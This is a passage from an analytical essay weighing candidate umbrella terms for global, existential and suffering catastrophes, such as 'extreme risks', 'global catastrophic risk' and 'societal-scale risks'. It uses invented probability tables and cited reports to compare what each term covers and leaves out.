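Someone who thinks an existential catastrophe is 100 times as bad can say "existential" and leave out almost none of the expected harm, while someone who thinks it is only twice as bad can say "global". The choice is hardest at $k = 15$, where either word leaves out a seventh of the expected harm. At any other value of $k$, one of the two words leaves out less.

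A group needs a common term more if its members disagree about $k$. If a committee discusses only existential catastrophes, a member who thinks these are twice as bad will judge that it ignores more than half of the expected harm. If it discusses only global catastrophes, a member who thinks existential ones are 100 times as bad will judge that it ignores 16% of the harm. "Global" is therefore a tolerable compromise, but the second member may object that the missing 16% is entirely permanent losses.

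The result also depends on the chance of a catastrophe that is existential but not global, such as a bloodless dystopia. If that chance were 10% instead of 1%, and existential catastrophes were 100 times as bad as recoverable global ones, "global" would cover only about a third of the harm. If they were only twice as bad, "existential" would cover 67% and "global" 56%, so neither would be a good substitute for a term covering both. The people with most reason to want Arepo's term are therefore those who expect many permanent losses without mass death, but don't think such losses are vastly worse than a recoverable disaster.

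### "Extreme risks"

A phrase close to what Arepo wanted already existed. *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), a report for the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, used "extreme risks" for "high-impact threats which have a global reach", and included both global catastrophic risks and existential risks among them. It came out in June 2021, fifteen months before Arepo's comment.

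Ord and colleagues described a global catastrophic risk as one that could cause a significant loss of life or value across the world, and gave the death of a tenth of humanity as a rough guide. They defined existential risk almost as Bostrom did, but wrote that existential risks, "unlike global catastrophic risks", leave no chance of meaningful recovery. This wording suggests that extinction is not a global catastrophe, whereas Aird's diagram shows it as both global and existential.

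A term for the union is much more useful if the categories don't overlap. In the invented example, "global" would then cover only the 15% chance of a recoverable disaster and leave out the entire 6% chance of an existential one, so it could no longer stand in for the union, however bad one thinks existential catastrophes are.

Ord and colleagues used "extreme risks" less consistently than their definition suggests. In their introduction, they apply it to the threats that arose once humans might be able to destroy themselves, which is close to existential risk. In their summary, they urge Britain to prepare for "the next extreme risk event" after Covid-19, which implies that Covid was one too, although its death toll was far below the tenth of humanity they give as a rough guide.

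Ord, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Mercer loosened the definition in *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a later note from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They kept the phrase "high-impact threats with a global reach" but dropped the two categories, so the definition no longer specifies how large an impact has to be.

The phrase also makes probabilities easy to misread. In the Future of Humanity Institute's announcement of the 2021 report, Ord estimated the chance of existential catastrophe at one in six, then warned against continuing at "a level of extreme risk like this". The chance of an extreme event in the wider sense must be at least as high, and could be several times higher, because such events include disasters from which humanity recovers.

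"Extreme risk" also has a different everyday meaning. A forecaster who warns of an extreme risk of wildfire usually means that a dangerous fire is likely, whereas Ord and colleagues stress that the risks they discuss are unlikely in any given year. "Extreme" describes the chance when it ought to describe the event, which may be why they had to write "extreme risk event". "Extreme catastrophe" would be clearer and would fit Aird's distinction between a risk and a catastrophe.

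### "Global catastrophic risk" as an umbrella

Another option is to use "global catastrophic risk" for all three categories, much as Bostrom and Cirkovic did in 2008. People who study these risks often still use it this way, and nobody would have to learn a new term.

But the umbrella term doesn't cover all existential, global and suffering catastrophes unless one also changes its definition. Bostrom and Cirkovic's definition leaves out a peaceful religious lock-in, while Yassif's includes it but excludes many disasters from which people recover.

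Even with a better definition, listeners may take the umbrella term to mean the milder cases, just as someone who orders a rectangular table probably doesn't expect a square one, although a square is a rectangle. An official who thinks everyone may die but warns of a "global catastrophe" is telling the truth but understating the danger. The umbrella term also leaves no short name for a catastrophe that is global but not existential, the kind governments have the most experience with.

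### Naming both categories

The simplest way to cover two categories is to name them both. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing note for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, does this in its subtitle, "Governing the Drivers of Global and Existential Catastrophes". American law uses a similar phrase, "global catastrophic and existential threats".

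Joining the two terms with "and" is slightly ambiguous. "Global and existential catastrophes" can mean catastrophes of either kind, but "a global and existential catastrophe" sounds like a single event that is both. A writer who means either kind can write "global or existential catastrophe" instead.

The definitions of the two terms cause more trouble than the conjunction that joins them. Stauffer and colleagues define global catastrophic risks as events that could kill at least a tenth of humanity or alter its future course, "but from which recovery is possible". They define existential risks as events that could cause human extinction or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide. Read strictly, neither definition covers a permanent world dictatorship under which society continues to function. The first excludes it because recovery is impossible, and the second because it involves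 neither extinction nor collapse.

A phrase that joins two names covers the full range of catastrophes only if their definitions leave no gap between them. A dictatorship that lasted fifty years could qualify as a global catastrophe, because it would alter humanity's course and people could recover from it. The combined phrase therefore covers a temporary dictatorship but not a permanent one, which is worse. Stauffer and colleagues probably didn't intend this gap, and stretching "collapse" to include the loss of free institutions could close it.

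Stauffer and colleagues also quote António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, who called for an effort to define "the extreme, catastrophic and existential risks that we face". He listed extreme risks beside the other two, whereas Ord and colleagues had used "extreme risks" as the category that contains both. A civil servant who read both documents could reasonably ask whether an existential risk is a kind of extreme risk or something beyond it.

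### "Societal-scale risks" and other candidates

AI researchers made "societal-scale risks" better known in 2023. In the one-sentence statement in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they said that the whole world should make it a priority to prevent AI from causing extinction, and grouped this danger with "other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The word "other" implies that extinction is itself a societal-scale risk. The phrase could therefore serve as a common term for extinction and other catastrophes, although Critch had suggested it for very bad outcomes other than extinction.

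The statement doesn't define the phrase, and its two examples don't settle how severe a risk must be to count. Bova's *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* quotes Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, on "numerous pathways to societal-scale risks from AI". One was the use of AI to create biological weapons more deadly than natural pandemics, which clearly belongs in the union. But TechSpot reported that the Center's list of AI risks also included perpetuating bias. Biased hiring software can affect a whole society without threatening the world's population or its long-term future, so the phrase is much too wide for Arepo's purpose if it includes such cases.

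The post that Arepo commented on already had an informal umbrella term for the whole subject. In his introduction to the Venn diagrams, Aird hoped that they would make people think more clearly about "large-scale risks", a phrase he never defined.

The table compares the candidates with the union of global and existential catastrophes:

| Candidate | What it covers | What it wrongly includes | What it leaves out |
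|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme risks | Both categories | Possibly much smaller threats, because the definition has no minimum size | Nothing by definition |
| Global catastrophic risk, as an umbrella | Global catastrophes, including extinction and collapse | Nothing | Permanent losses that do little visible damage |
| Global and existential catastrophes, as the UN note defines them | Recoverable global disasters, extinction and irreversible collapse | Nothing obvious | Permanent dystopias without collapse |
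| Societal-scale risks | Extinction, pandemics and nuclear war | Problems confined to one society | Nothing clear, since it has no definition |
| Doom | Extinction, other permanent losses and s-risks | Suffering catastrophes that are neither global nor existential | Global catastrophes from which people recover |
| Longtermist regress | Any noteworthy fall in the expected value of the long-term future | Recessions and failing states | Global catastrophes with no lasting effect |
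| Large-scale risks | All three of Aird's categories | National disasters, on a loose reading | Nothing clear, since it has no definition |

"Longtermist regress" doesn't cover global catastrophes with no lasting effect, so Arepo's own vocabulary lacks the term that Arepo had asked for a few weeks earlier.

Most of the candidates are also poor names for a category that includes suffering catastrophes. Only "doom", as Colbourn proposed it, explicitly includes s-risks. Stauffer and colleagues mention "great suffering" among the effects of a global catastrophe, but they list it with loss of life and damage to governments, economies and security, so they seem to mean human suffering. Ord and colleagues introduce extreme risks as threats to humanity, but it would be odd to use that phrase for a distant colony of suffering digital minds if people founded it and flourished everywhere else.

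"Large-scale catastrophe" would fit the colony. The phrase doesn't imply that the victims are human or that the harm is permanent, and most people could roughly guess its meaning. But it could also describe a flood that displaces a million people, so anyone who used it to cover existential, global and suffering catastrophes would still have to specify a minimum scale.

### Whether the concept is useful enough to name

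In *Against jargon*, the philosopher Amanda Askell says a new word can be worthwhile for a concept that is "both useful and relatively well defined, but takes too long to express". The word "gold", for example, saves people from repeating "that sparkly yellow stuff". Askell reserves "jargon" for new terms whose benefits don't outweigh their drawbacks in a particular setting, so the same word can be jargon in a speech to voters and a useful term among specialists.

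A common term could be useful because many catastrophes share causes. Stauffer and colleagues started from a UN list of 302 hazards and asked experts which might become global or existential catastrophes. They used 254 responses, a literature review and two consultations to identify ten hazards, including volcanic gases, deadly pandemics, nuclear weapons and international armed conflict. They added climate change and AI as processes that could create or worsen hazards.

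Many of the dangerous hazards could spread by themselves, affect several systems at once and overwhelm the usual emergency response. Stauffer and colleagues argued that governments could prepare for these features without a complete list of hazards. They also thought existing definitions focus too much on how a catastrophe ends, when people need to know how it grows.

A common term would be most useful when nobody knows which kind of catastrophe is coming. In the first hour of a nuclear war, nobody could say whether it would kill millions of people, end industrial civilisation for a few centuries or end it permanently. An official who wants to prevent the war does not need to know which, and a common term would let the official describe the danger without claiming to know the outcome.

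But this evidence supports the existing terms at least as much as a new one. If the two categories overlap as they do in Aird's diagram, "global catastrophe" already covers pandemics and nuclear wars, including any that kill everyone. A term covering both categories would add only the catastrophes that are existential but not global, such as a popular and peaceful religious lock-in. These have the least in common with the hazards on the UN list. A lock-in may be irreversible, but it need not spread like a disease, kill anyone or overwhelm an emergency service, and plans to contain a pandemic would not help prevent it.

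The argument from common causes is much stronger if one defines global catastrophes as recoverable, as Stauffer and colleagues do. Extinction and permanent collapse then fall outside the global category, even though the same war could cause any of these outcomes, and people need some way to group them. But defining global catastrophes by their damage alone would remove that need.

### Whether the concept is well defined

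The union of the three categories is in one respect clearer than "existential catastrophe". Suppose that a nuclear war kills half of humanity. To decide whether this is existential, we must know whether the survivors will ever rebuild, and how much potential remains if they only partly succeed. The war belongs to the union either way, because it is a global catastrophe. The vague border of the existential category matters only for events that aren't also global, which make up 1 of the 21 percentage points in the invented example.

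The border of the global category is still vague, however. Stauffer and colleagues set the threshold at a tenth of humanity but call the figure arbitrary, and they mention a proposal to raise it to a quarter. Depending on the threshold, estimates of the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 can be as far apart as 90% and 9%, and estimates for the union can differ by nearly as much.

Arepo seems to have seen part of this difficulty, and thought that people "might need multiple terms" to deal with the ambiguity and uncertainty. The number grows quickly. If each of the three categories has just two common definitions, each pair has $2 \times 2 = 4$ possible unions, and all three together have $2^3 = 8$. The total is

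$$3 \times 4 + 8 = 20.$$

People are unlikely to learn twenty terms for these catastrophes. A single term with a stated threshold would be easier to learn, but most of the precision would come from the threshold.

### Whether it takes too long to say

The union does poorly on this part of Askell's test, because a common term would save few words. "Global or existential catastrophe" has four words and "global, existential or suffering catastrophe" has five, so a single adjective would save two words in the first phrase and three in the second. The word "limit" saves mathematicians much more, because the full definition takes a sentence and is easy to get wrong.

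A short term could still be useful in a treaty or a long survey that would otherwise repeat the full phrase many times. Its writers can define "extreme catastrophe" at the start, including the threshold, and use the term from then on without anyone else having to adopt it.

A term meant for everyone has greater drawbacks. *Against jargon* warns that new terms can put off newcomers, make it harder to talk to outsiders and make a vague concept seem exact. Newcomers already have to learn that an existential catastrophe can leave everyone alive and that a global one can leave whole continents unharmed, and a fourth technical term would give them more to learn. Askell also recommends words close to a common description of the thing, so that people who don't know the definition still get roughly the right idea. "Extreme catastrophe" and "large-scale catastrophe" do this reasonably well, but "longtermist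 regress" does it badly.

Ordinary words can still make an idea seem more important than it is, which is one of the problems with names that Askell describes. People who often hear about "the risk of extreme catastrophe" may start to treat the union as a single thing whose total probability ought to fall.

### When the union hides a difference

The total can be a poor measure of progress. Suppose, with the same invented chances, that an existential catastrophe is 100 times as bad as one that is only global, and that a funder is considering three projects. The first prevents some recoverable disasters, and the second prevents some existential ones. The third prevents no disasters but helps survivors rebuild, so that some catastrophes that would have been permanent become recoverable.

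| Project | Global only | Existential | Union | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 6% | 21% | 615 |
| Prevent recoverable disasters | 13% | 6% | 19% | 613 |
| Prevent existential catastrophes | 15% | 4% | 19% | 415 |
| Help survivors to rebuild | 17% | 4% | 21% | 417 |

Both prevention projects reduce the union by two percentage points, but preventing existential catastrophes does 100 times as much good as preventing recoverable disasters. Helping survivors to rebuild leaves the union at 21%, yet it removes almost a third of the expected harm. Even if existential catastrophes were only twice as bad as recoverable disasters, helping survivors to rebuild would do as much good as preventing those disasters.

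The union is therefore more suitable for planning prevention than for planning recovery. Stauffer and colleagues recommend looking for "circuit-breaker" actions, which stop a disaster from growing. A quarantine that ends a pandemic in its first week prevents a catastrophe whether it would have been global, existential or both, so the health officials who order it don't need to know which. The distinction matters more to people who store seeds and technical manuals for the survivors of a collapse, because their work is most valuable if the collapse would otherwise have been permanent.
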